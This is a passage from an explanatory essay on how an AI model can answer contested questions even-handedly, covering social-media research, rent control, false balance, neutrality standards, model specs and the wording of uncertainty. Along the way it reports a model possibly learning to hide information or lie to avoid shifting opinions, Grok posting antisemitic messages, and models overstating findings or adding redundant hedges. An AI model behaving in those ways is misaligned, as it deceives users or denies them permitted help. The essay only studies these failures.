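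The psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent critic of Haidt, argues that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more. Following the same teenagers over time helps to test this. In *New large study finds little evidence*, Cheng and Humphrey (2026) describe a study of about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* reports that pupils whose use increased did not have more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 Melbourne children from primary school and found a small increase in the risk of serious depressive symptoms among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, compared with those who used it for less than one. Both studies relied on teenagers' own reports of their use, and a yearly survey would miss any harm that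 came and went within weeks.

The best natural experiment supports Haidt and Twenge. Facebook opened to US colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used the staggered dates to compare students who already had access with students who didn't, and found that Facebook worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Sceptics prefer to cite randomised experiments, which usually ask people to use less social media. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 of them and found an average benefit of about 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

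These two effects are almost the same size, although people cite one as evidence of harm and the other as evidence that there is little to worry about. The largest experiment found effects in the same range. Hunt Allcott and his colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 Americans to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Those who stopped for six weeks felt better by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The effect on the average adult user is probably real but small.

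The implications for teenagers are much less clear, because nearly all the experiments used adults. Haidt also argues that the experiments test the wrong thing, since a girl who quits alone loses touch with her friends, while a whole class that quits might spend more time together. If he is right, the experiments underestimate the harm. But this argument also makes his theory harder to test, and it shouldn't count as evidence for the theory. A Georgetown University trial, *Does Social Media Impact Adolescent Mental Health?*, aimed to recruit 500 children aged 11 to 14. According to its registration, it is the first field experiment at that age.

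The newest reviews haven't settled the matter. In March 2026 academics at New York University, where Haidt works, wrote in the World Happiness Report that there was now "overwhelming evidence" of harm, according to The Independent's *Social media 'not safe for teenagers', new report warns* (2026). JAMA Medical News' *Major Meta-Analysis Links Social Media to Worse Youth Mental Health* (2026) also reported a link, but a link doesn't prove that social media is the cause. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, still sees many gaps in the research.

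Some recent results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, young adults reported about a quarter fewer symptoms of depression after a week off social media. But participants chose whether to take the break, so those who did may have been the people who most expected it to help, and there was no randomised control group. In a British pilot with 309 households, teenagers reported better sleep and concentration after a month of social media restrictions, according to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*. The teenagers knew which restrictions they were under and what the pilot was for, which can affect how people report their sleep and concentration.

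Politicians of both parties in the US have supported restrictions, and in December 2025 Australia banned social media accounts for children under 16. Even if social media is harmful, a ban can fail because children may get round it. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartphones, Social Media, and Adolescent Health Outcomes* (2026) describes research in which pupils at schools that restricted phones used them more after school, and their well-being was no better. An effective ban can also hurt teenagers who depend on these apps to stay in touch, and EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* warns of temporary isolation and anxiety. Those who favour a ban now must also decide how much evidence of harm they need before limiting what teenagers may read and say.

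An assistant could say: "Teenagers who use social media a lot have somewhat worse mental health on average, but some of them may use it more because they're already unhappy. Experiments, mostly with adults, suggest that cutting back helps a little. Researchers don't yet know how much harm social media does to teenagers, or how much of the rise in depression it explains."

### How firm are the four causal claims?

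Two of the four findings contain claims that deserve different levels of confidence, so the table lists six.

| Causal claim | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A gun at home raises the risk of suicide | Strong | How large the effect is, since some people buy a gun because they are suicidal |
| Past US minimum wage increases caused no large overall job losses | Fairly strong | Whether the true effect is zero or a small loss |
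| Divorce harms children's later lives on average | Moderate | Whether these children would have done better if their parents had stayed together |
| More guns cause more homicides | Moderate for homes, weaker for cities and states | Whether danger and crime lead people to buy guns |
| Social media worsens teenagers' mental health | Moderate for a small effect | Whether results from adults apply to teenagers |
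| Social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression | Weak | Whether such small effects could add up to so large a rise |

The claim about guns and suicide is the firmest because the effect is large and different kinds of studies find it. A confounder is unlikely to produce a threefold difference, and the Israeli soldiers didn't choose to leave their rifles at the base. The American evidence on divorce comes from a design that removes much of the difference between families, but it depends heavily on one new working paper, and a similar study in Sweden found no effect. A second large sibling study with the same result would justify more confidence.

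The dispute over minimum wages is heated but fairly narrow. The most pessimistic estimates in the recent US studies are job losses of a few percent, and an assistant can confidently rule out a loss of a quarter of all restaurant jobs. Social media researchers, by contrast, roughly agree on the small effects they have measured but disagree about effects that nobody has measured well, such as what would happen if a whole school quit at once.

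## What does even-handedness require when the evidence favours one side?

Fairness is harder to define when most of the evidence favours one side. One example is rent control, which limits how fast landlords may raise rents. In 2012 the University of Chicago asked its panel of economists whether they agreed that rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. About 81% disagreed and 2% agreed.

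The best-known recent study supports the majority view. In 1994 San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980 but left newer ones exempt. The economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared the two groups and found that landlords who came under rent control cut the rental housing they offered by 15%, by redeveloping or by selling to people who would live there. But their existing tenants were more likely to stay in their homes.

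Rent control is more popular on the left, so the finding about supply suits the right. An assistant that wants to be fair could give each side equal space, look for an answer that equal shares of both sides would call fair, or apply the same standards of evidence to both sides and report the result.

These ideals produce different answers about rent control. Under equal space, the assistant would write one paragraph arguing that rent control increases the supply of rental housing and another arguing that it reduces it, and many readers would conclude that economists are split. Under equal approval, its answer would depend on what supporters and opponents say in surveys. Under equal standards, it would say that rent control probably reduces supply but helps tenants already in controlled apartments.

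The same choice arises when the evidence favours the left. The economist Ran Abramitzky and his colleagues found that immigrant men in the United States are now about 60% less likely to be in prison than US-born men. Imprisonment is an imperfect measure of crime, partly because the government deports some offenders. Still, an assistant that gave equal space to the claim that immigrants commit more crime would mislead readers about the American evidence. Anyone who wants equal space for both sides on immigration but equal standards on rent control, or the reverse, is choosing the ideal that gives the answer they like.

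An assistant has more reason to give both views similar space on the question of what should be done, because the answer depends partly on whether the interests of current tenants matter more than those of future ones, which no study can settle.

### False balance in the news

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained all of it. Most climate scientists already accepted the first view, so these articles looked fair but gave readers a poor picture of the science.

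Stating the consensus may not be enough to prevent this. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how the Chicago economists had voted on several questions, and also gave some of them a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which economists nearly agreed from questions on which they were split, even though they had seen the votes. An assistant that reports an 81% to 2% vote and then quotes one economist from each side could have the same effect. It would do better to explain why the minority's argument failed to persuade the others.

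But people can also call something false balance when the evidence is less one-sided than they think. In early 2020 many news organisations treated the idea that the COVID-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory as a debunked conspiracy theory. US intelligence agencies later disagreed about whether a laboratory accident or natural spread from animals was more likely. The reporters who left out the laboratory theory had misjudged the evidence, and including it would not have been false balance.

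Wikipedia's due weight rule requires editors to represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, however popular it is with the public or the editors. The article on the Earth, for instance, does not discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat. An account of rent control that followed this rule would give most of its space to the evidence that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing.

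Due weight works only as well as the choice of reliable sources. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, argues that its editors now favour left-leaning outlets and shut out conservative views that deserve a hearing. An assistant that measured weight by counting academic papers would face a similar complaint, since most social scientists are on the left and journals mainly publish statistically significant results. An assistant should give more weight to the view with better studies behind it, even if fewer people have written in its favour.

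### Equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective among others. The best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that both sides approve of equally. Stray presents this as a way to measure part of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, the hope that all the major participants in a dispute can agree that an article describes their views accurately.

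Stray illustrates the idea with three answers that a small language model gave when he asked whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One leaned towards no, another leaned towards yes, and the third gave arguments for both. He expects that the third would come closest to maximum equal approval, but he did not survey anyone. He warns that approval could be as low as 20% on each side, because partisans tend to see even careful news stories as hostile to them.

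Genocide is partly a legal and moral question. On an empirical question such as rent control, equal approval can favour a worse answer. Suppose a survey gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Answer about rent control and supply | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| "It usually reduces the supply of rental housing." | 45% | 85% |
| "It usually reduces supply, but it helps current tenants stay in their homes." | 60% | 70% |
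| "Economists are evenly divided." | 55% | 55% |

The third answer is false, but it is the only one that both sides approve of equally. More people on each side prefer the second. Stray sometimes describes his standard as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. The second answer would win on that version because at least 60% of each side approves of it. But if approval of the false answer rose to 65% on both sides, that answer would win on either version.

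Stray replies that if people care about accuracy, they will refuse to call a sloppy answer fair, so the winning answer should also be among the most rigorous. This may often be true. But some supporters of rent control will mark down an accurate answer because they believe something false about supply, and the survey counts their complaint the same as one about a real mistake. The larger the share of one side that believes the error, the more an assistant gains by leaving out the correction.

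Stray offers maximum equal approval only as a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge", and good evidence about supply is arguably knowledge of that kind. He also accepts that an answer need not include every view, and suggests that three to five groups may be the most anyone can survey in practice. His standard is more useful for policy questions, where nobody can be shown to be wrong, and for finding what an answer has left out.

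Stray argues that an assistant can change people's political opinions without being biased, because good arguments ought to persuade people. He describes an experiment in which people who discussed politics with several language models became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, and he argues that this is not by itself evidence of bias. A developer who wanted an assistant never to change political opinions could train it to have no effect on voting, but the model might learn to hide information or lie to keep people from changing their minds.

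### Is neutrality possible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), the computer scientist Jillian Fisher and her colleagues argue that developers cannot avoid political choices, because they have to decide which texts to train a model on, which answers to reward and which topics to treat as controversial. Silence has political effects too. If an assistant refuses to discuss rent control, it helps whichever side would have lost support once people heard the evidence.

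Stray raises a related problem with objectivity. An assistant told to "just present the facts" must still decide which facts matter, and someone who chooses among true facts can tell almost any story. Objectivity is therefore an incomplete guide, but it still rules out saying that economists are evenly divided on a question where they voted 81% to 2%.

Fisher and her colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. For a single answer, an assistant can refuse, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views or be open about its bias. Developers can also make an assistant respond in the same way to every political view, have it examine its own answers for bias, or publish information about how they built it. The last option is to offer people a range of assistants with different leanings.

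Refusing to answer treats both sides alike but leaves the user without an answer. Presenting several views works well on a policy question but risks false balance on a factual question where the evidence favours one side. Having many assistants would help only people who consult more than one, and Stray worries that most would stick with whichever assistant agreed with them. Openness has fewer drawbacks, because users on both sides can check an assistant's reasons when it explains why it trusts one study more than another.

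### What the companies ask of their assistants

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its assistant should behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". They also want it to be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics and to choose neutral terms over loaded ones where possible.

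Because of the word "or" in the rule, an assistant might decide that the lack of moral consensus on rent control calls for balance on the whole subject, including the question about supply. An assistant that applies the rule to each of the four levels separately would instead report the evidence on supply as it stands and present several views on whether a city should limit rents.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. In March 2020, for example, the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An assistant that treated every official statement as settled would have repeated the error. But official bodies are right more often than most of their critics, so an assistant needs a specific reason to disagree with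 one, such as a better study. It should require the same kind of reason whether the official position suits the left or the right.

Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to make a debating app that argues for one side. Users can also ask for a one-sided essay. Writing one does not break Anthropic's honesty rules, because both the user and Claude know the essay isn't Claude's sincere view.

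OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models may take a side when a user asks but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) adds that they should not adopt a viewpoint just because they guess that the user would prefer it. Under this rule against sycophancy, a user who sounds conservative should get the same account of immigrant crime as one who sounds progressive.

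An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", which TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* discussed. In that version, OpenAI asked its assistant to give each view attention according to its support, and to explain on factual questions which views had stronger scientific support. This is close to Wikipedia's policy of due weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

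OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and contested findings produce many of these. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so neither company's document is evidence of how its assistant behaves.

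Elon Musk's company xAI has taken a more combative approach. In July 2025, its published instructions for the assistant Grok included a rule not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and another to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. The first rule sensibly requires substantiation, but an even-handed version would require the same for politically correct claims. The second singles out the media, although politicians and business owners have biases too. xAI removed the first rule within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

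### The US government's rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

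The order applies only to federal purchases, though companies often sell very similar models to the public. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two conditions into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The office mainly asks companies to provide documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for users to report biased answers. A company that breaks the terms can lose its contract.

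Most people on the left and right could accept the truth-seeking condition as written, and it is close to a requirement for equal standards of evidence. The neutrality condition is less even-handed, because DEI is the only ideology it names. The words "such as" leave room for others, but an agency that checked only for left-wing dogma would miss a model whose answers slanted to the right.

The two conditions could also conflict. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI, and some claims about racial bias are testable. Researchers led by the economist Patrick Kline sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large US companies, and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about 2 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. A truthful assistant has to report this result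 when a user asks about discrimination in hiring. Because the order criticises suppressing facts about race or sex, the assistant must be equally willing to report that homicide rates differ greatly between racial groups in the United States. A user can't learn from either pattern what caused it or what to do about it.

### How much evidence is enough?

Someone must still decide when the evidence is strong enough to say "rent control reduces supply" without qualification. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot make such decisions without value judgments. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this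 the argument from inductive risk.

A little arithmetic shows how it works. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the cost of asserting it if it is false, and b the cost of staying silent if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × b. Asserting it is therefore the better choice when:

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that social media does serious harm to teenagers. A worried parent may think that missing a real harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, and so accept the claim once its probability passes 20%. A free-speech advocate may think that a false alarm is four times as bad as missing a real harm, because it could lead to a needless ban, and so accept the claim only once its probability passes 80%. The parent would say that social media is harmful and the advocate would say that nobody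 has shown it, though they agree about the evidence.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. An assistant could tell both users that the chance is about 60%. Rudner had anticipated this and objected that a scientist who reports 60% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that 60% is the right figure.

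In 2000, Heather Douglas gave a concrete example of the problem from studies of whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in rats. Experts who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Someone who fears missing a danger more than needless regulation may be more likely to call a borderline slide cancerous. Social scientists face similar choices when they decide which states to compare or which years to include.

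Values can therefore affect a probability before anyone reports it, but their influence has limits. The philosopher Gregor Betz argues that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. If they can't tell whether the chance is 50% or 70%, they can say it is in that range, and this will be acceptable to people with very different values.

An assistant has an extra reason to avoid using its own threshold for evidence, because its users disagree about which mistakes are worst. It can at least use the same threshold for both sides. If it requires a randomised trial before saying that cash payments help poor children develop, it should also require one before saying that relationship lessons keep couples together.

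Personal advice is different, because the stakes are often clear. If a user says that her brother is suicidal and has a gun at home, the assistant should urge her to get the gun out of the house, even if the evidence were much weaker than it is. It doesn't need to exaggerate the evidence, because it can explain that the precaution has little downside and could save his life.

### Words and omissions

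An assistant can take a side through its choice of words even when every claim it makes is true. In US surveys from the 1980s, about a quarter of people said the government spent too little on "welfare", but nearly two-thirds said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Most people who heard these terms were probably thinking of many of the same programmes, though the terms don't mean exactly the same thing.

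Some terms imply an answer to the question under discussion. "Job-killing minimum wage" implies an effect that economists are still measuring, and "living wage" suggests that paying less is unjust. "Broken home" and "death tax" are also loaded. An assistant can say "minimum wage", "single-parent family" and "estate tax" instead without losing information.

A term can also mislead readers about what it covers. "Gun violence kills more than 40,000 Americans a year" is accurate if "violence" includes suicide, but many readers will picture 40,000 murders. "Gun deaths" is clearer, especially if the assistant adds that most of them are suicides. Counting only murders would also mislead readers, because it would leave out most of the deaths.

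Sometimes no neutral word exists. In an argument about abortion, "fetus" is the medical term, but many opponents of abortion find it cold, and many supporters of abortion rights object to "unborn child". An assistant that copied each user's vocabulary to please them would give the two sides answers that lean in different directions. It can instead use the medical term with everyone, without correcting users who prefer another.

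What an assistant leaves out can matter more than the words it uses. Askell and Carlsmith list selective emphasis and technically true statements among the forms of deception that Claude must avoid. US homicides jumped 29% in 2020, for example, but the rate was still about a third lower than in 1991. People can exaggerate or play down the problem by quoting only one of these facts, so a user who asks whether murder is getting worse needs both.

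Findings can differ between countries as well as over time. Immigrants in the United States are less likely to be in prison than people born there, but in Sweden a government study found that foreign-born people were about 2.5 times as likely to be suspected of a crime as people born there to two Swedish-born parents. An assistant that cited only one of these countries in answer to a general question about immigrants and crime would mislead the user. If the user asked about the United States, though, mentioning Sweden would suggest a doubt that the American data don't support.

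A reasonable test for including a fact is whether it would change a careful reader's answer to the user's question. Stray's survey question can help developers apply this test, because people on the losing side of an argument are good at noticing what an answer has omitted. Supporters of rent control might complain that an answer ignored the tenants it helped stay in their homes. The San Francisco study confirms that these tenants exist, so the answer should mention them. If the supporters also claim that rent control doesn't reduce supply, the developer should check that claim and leave the answer unchanged if the evidence doesn't support it.

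## How should an answer word its uncertainty?

The sentence "Research suggests that a higher minimum wage may cost jobs" could express any of three doubts. Economists may be unsure whether there is an effect on jobs. They may be confident that some jobs disappear but unsure how many. Or they may have good estimates for past increases but not know whether these apply to a much larger one. A restaurant owner would plan differently in each case, and she can't tell from the word "may" which one applies.

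An assistant can have one of these doubts without the others. With guns and suicide, for example, the main doubt is about the size of the effect. If an assistant adds "may" to every claim on the subject, readers can't tell the well-supported claims from the doubtful ones. It could instead say: "A gun at home raises the risk of suicide. Men in California who owned handguns died by suicide at about three times the rate of other men, though the gun itself may explain only part of that difference."

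### Two systems for grading certainty

Climate scientists and medical researchers have both tried to standardise the wording of doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, uses a fixed list of likelihood words. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define them as follows:

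| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel's authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. They should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, so "about as likely as not" means they have good grounds for a probability near 50%. They can't use it when they don't know. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they should say how confident they are in the direction and why. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact, without a qualifier.

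Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. *Safety outcomes of direct oral anticoagulants in older adults with atrial fibrillation* lists five problems for which reviewers lower the rating: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies tested different people or treatments from the ones in question) and publication bias. Observational evidence starts at low certainty. According to *Dose–response relationship between physical activity and mortality in adults with noncommunicable diseases*, reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if the remaining confounders would have hidden the effect. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer would start at low and rise, because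 the effect is very large and grows with the dose.

Each rating has its own verb. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives the standard wording, which would look like this for the after-school club:

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | "The club reduces arrests." |
| Moderate | "The club probably reduces arrests." |
| Low | "The club may reduce arrests." |
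| Very low | "The effect of the club on arrests is very uncertain." |

When certainty is very low, some reviewers go further and don't describe the findings. For such findings, *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* says only that the evidence is very uncertain, which stops readers from remembering a number that means little.

GRADE has two drawbacks for an assistant. Most research on guns, wages and families is observational, so an assistant that applied the starting points mechanically would say "may" about nearly everything, including the results of good natural experiments. The final rating also combines different kinds of doubt. Imprecision (doubt about the size of an effect) and indirectness (doubt about whether the finding applies to the case in question) both turn "reduces" into "probably reduces". Reviewers can fix this second problem by giving the reason along with the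 rating, as *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, recommends.

### What readers think "very likely" means

A fixed scale helps only if readers understand it as the writers do. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study in which 223 volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities its writers had in mind, giving a lowest and highest value for each. Of the 65 people who saw only the words, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, as the panel intended, and almost a third gave a range entirely below 90%. Another 67 people could open the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked, but only 6% of them gave a range entirely above 90%.

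Readers took the phrases to be less extreme than intended. About half the people in both groups thought that "very unlikely" meant something more probable than 10%. According to Fordham University, a later study by Budescu and others found the same pattern among more than 11,000 people in 24 countries, most of whom took "very likely" to mean around 70%. When the researchers printed the numbers next to the words, twice as many people interpreted the most extreme phrases correctly.

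Readers also interpret the same word differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Even official bodies define the word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO.

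An assistant that means "more than 90%" should write the number as well as the words, but only if it has a good basis for the number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which language models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Those models are old, but an invented percentage can still mislead readers because it looks more scientific than "probably". Numbers for the size of an effect are usually safer, because the assistant can take them from the studies themselves.

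### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many scientists and journalists worry that people will stop trusting them if they admit to doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

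Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence by 0.55. The range had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, while the sentence reduced it slightly. One experiment used statistics on migration, a contested subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but a statement of uncertainty did not affect them differently from other people.

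The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but they trusted it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

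These experiments tested doubt about measured quantities, and readers may react differently to doubt about a cause. It is reasonable for readers to trust an uncertain number slightly less, since it is less reliable than it looked. Still, the results are a good reason to prefer a range to a vague warning.

Adding only "estimated" or "around" to a figure did not make people see it as less certain, so these words don't work as a warning. Doubling or halving the range also made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, probably because they couldn't tell whether the range was wide. An assistant should therefore explain what a range means. For Dube's comparison of states, it could say, "Restaurant jobs grew by somewhere between 3% less and 3.6% more in the states that raised their minimum wage, so the data can't show whether the increases reduced or increased the number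 of jobs."

### Do language models preserve the researchers' doubts?

An assistant can also omit uncertainty that the researchers stated clearly. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 language models with the original abstracts and articles. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("statins reduce heart attacks"), changed a result from past to present tense, or recommended an action.

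Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the models summarised them, the number rose to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. In one case, researchers had reported that certain weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Asking for accuracy usually increased the number of summaries with broad conclusions. The number rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, although it fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

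A broad conclusion can be right. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation in this study, but the broader claim is often harmless and sometimes what the user needs to know. The human experts were also writing for other doctors, so they had a reason to be precise.

Readers do notice how a finding is worded. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people findings from psychology and medicine in different wordings. Compared with most scientists, laypeople thought that unquantified claims such as "statins reduce the risk" applied to more people and were more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings. A scientist may therefore mean such a claim more narrowly than the assistant or the user understands it.

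Newer models both overstate and understate the certainty of findings. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for The New York Times, and used another language model to judge whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original.

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
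| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

These rates are rough, since people agreed only weakly about which version sounded more certain. In tests on five smaller models, telling them to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered findings from 64% to 42%. The instructions also made the two kinds of error about equally common, but that balance doesn't help a user who gets one of the wrong answers.

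*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault in a more recent model. The researchers asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Two PhD students checked retractions against the full papers and found that most of those they checked corrected a real overstatement. They also checked 60 of the qualifications that GPT-6 Astra and two other models had added, and agreed that 36 were redundant. When asked only to polish the paragraphs, the models added almost no qualifications.

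Simply telling an assistant to be accurate or cautious therefore works poorly, because it can lead to either error. The assistant should compare its sentence with the researchers' own and check that the verb, the size of the effect and the population match.

### How users respond to hedged answers

Confident answers from language models change people's beliefs more and can lead them to rely on the models too much, according to several studies that Belem and colleagues cite. Hedging only partly solves this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment in which people made decisions with a language model's help. When uncertainty was marked for the answer as a whole, people became less confident in their own final answers. When it was marked for individual words or parts of words, they agreed with the model more often, and the researchers warn that such marks may not help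 people spot errors.

Marking the uncertainty of particular relationships also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. If an assistant attaches a separate doubt to each claim, users may treat the labels as a substitute for checking. Giving the reason for a doubt may help, since users can check the reason. Links may also help people find mistakes, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give a claim little support.

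### A poor answer and a better one

Suppose a user asks, "Is social media making teenagers depressed?" A poor answer would be:

> Studies suggest that social media may harm teenagers' mental health, but the issue is complex and more research is needed.

A better one would be:

> Social media probably makes teenagers' mental health a little worse on average. In experiments, people who cut back on it felt slightly better. If you ranked 100 people by how they feel, someone in the middle who cut back would move up about two to four places. But nearly all the participants were adults, and teenagers may react differently. Nobody has shown that social media explains most of the rise in teenage depression. A large trial in which whole classes of teenagers cut back together could change this answer.

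The poor answer hedges twice, with "suggest" and "may", so a reader can't tell whether the evidence is weak or the assistant is being polite. The better answer says "probably", because randomised experiments start at high certainty under GRADE and the use of adults is a reason to lower that by one level. A stricter reviewer might lower it again because the participants knew they were cutting back, which would turn "probably" into "may". Either word is defensible if the assistant uses the same one for other findings with equally good evidence.

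The poor answer omits the size of the effect, so a worried parent may imagine a large one. The better answer translates the experimental results, roughly 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations, into places in a ranking. It also mentions how people felt, because the experiments measured that, and feeling slightly worse is not the same as having depression.

The poor answer also makes a claim about teenagers without saying that the experiments mostly involved adults. The better answer gives this as its main source of doubt, which is more informative than "the issue is complex," a caveat that could follow any claim in social science. It also treats the effect on an average teenager separately from the cause of the national rise in depression, because there is much better evidence about the effect.

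Finally, an assistant should describe a trial that could change its conclusion, and what the trial would have to find, instead of saying only that "more research is needed". For example, if whole classes cut back and felt much better, the assistant should say that the harm is larger than it thought. If they felt no better, it should stop saying that there is probably harm.

### Are careful answers too long?

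The better answer is more than four times as long as the poor one, and many users will read only its first sentence. Liao and colleagues found some support for this worry in a study where four computer science PhD students read paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had either polished or revised to satisfy a reviewer. The students rated the revised versions harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 for the polished ones, on a seven-point scale) and thought the authors sounded much less certain. They still answered every comprehension question correctly, but results from four PhD students can't show how well a tired parent would understand such writing.

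A careful answer can be short, though:

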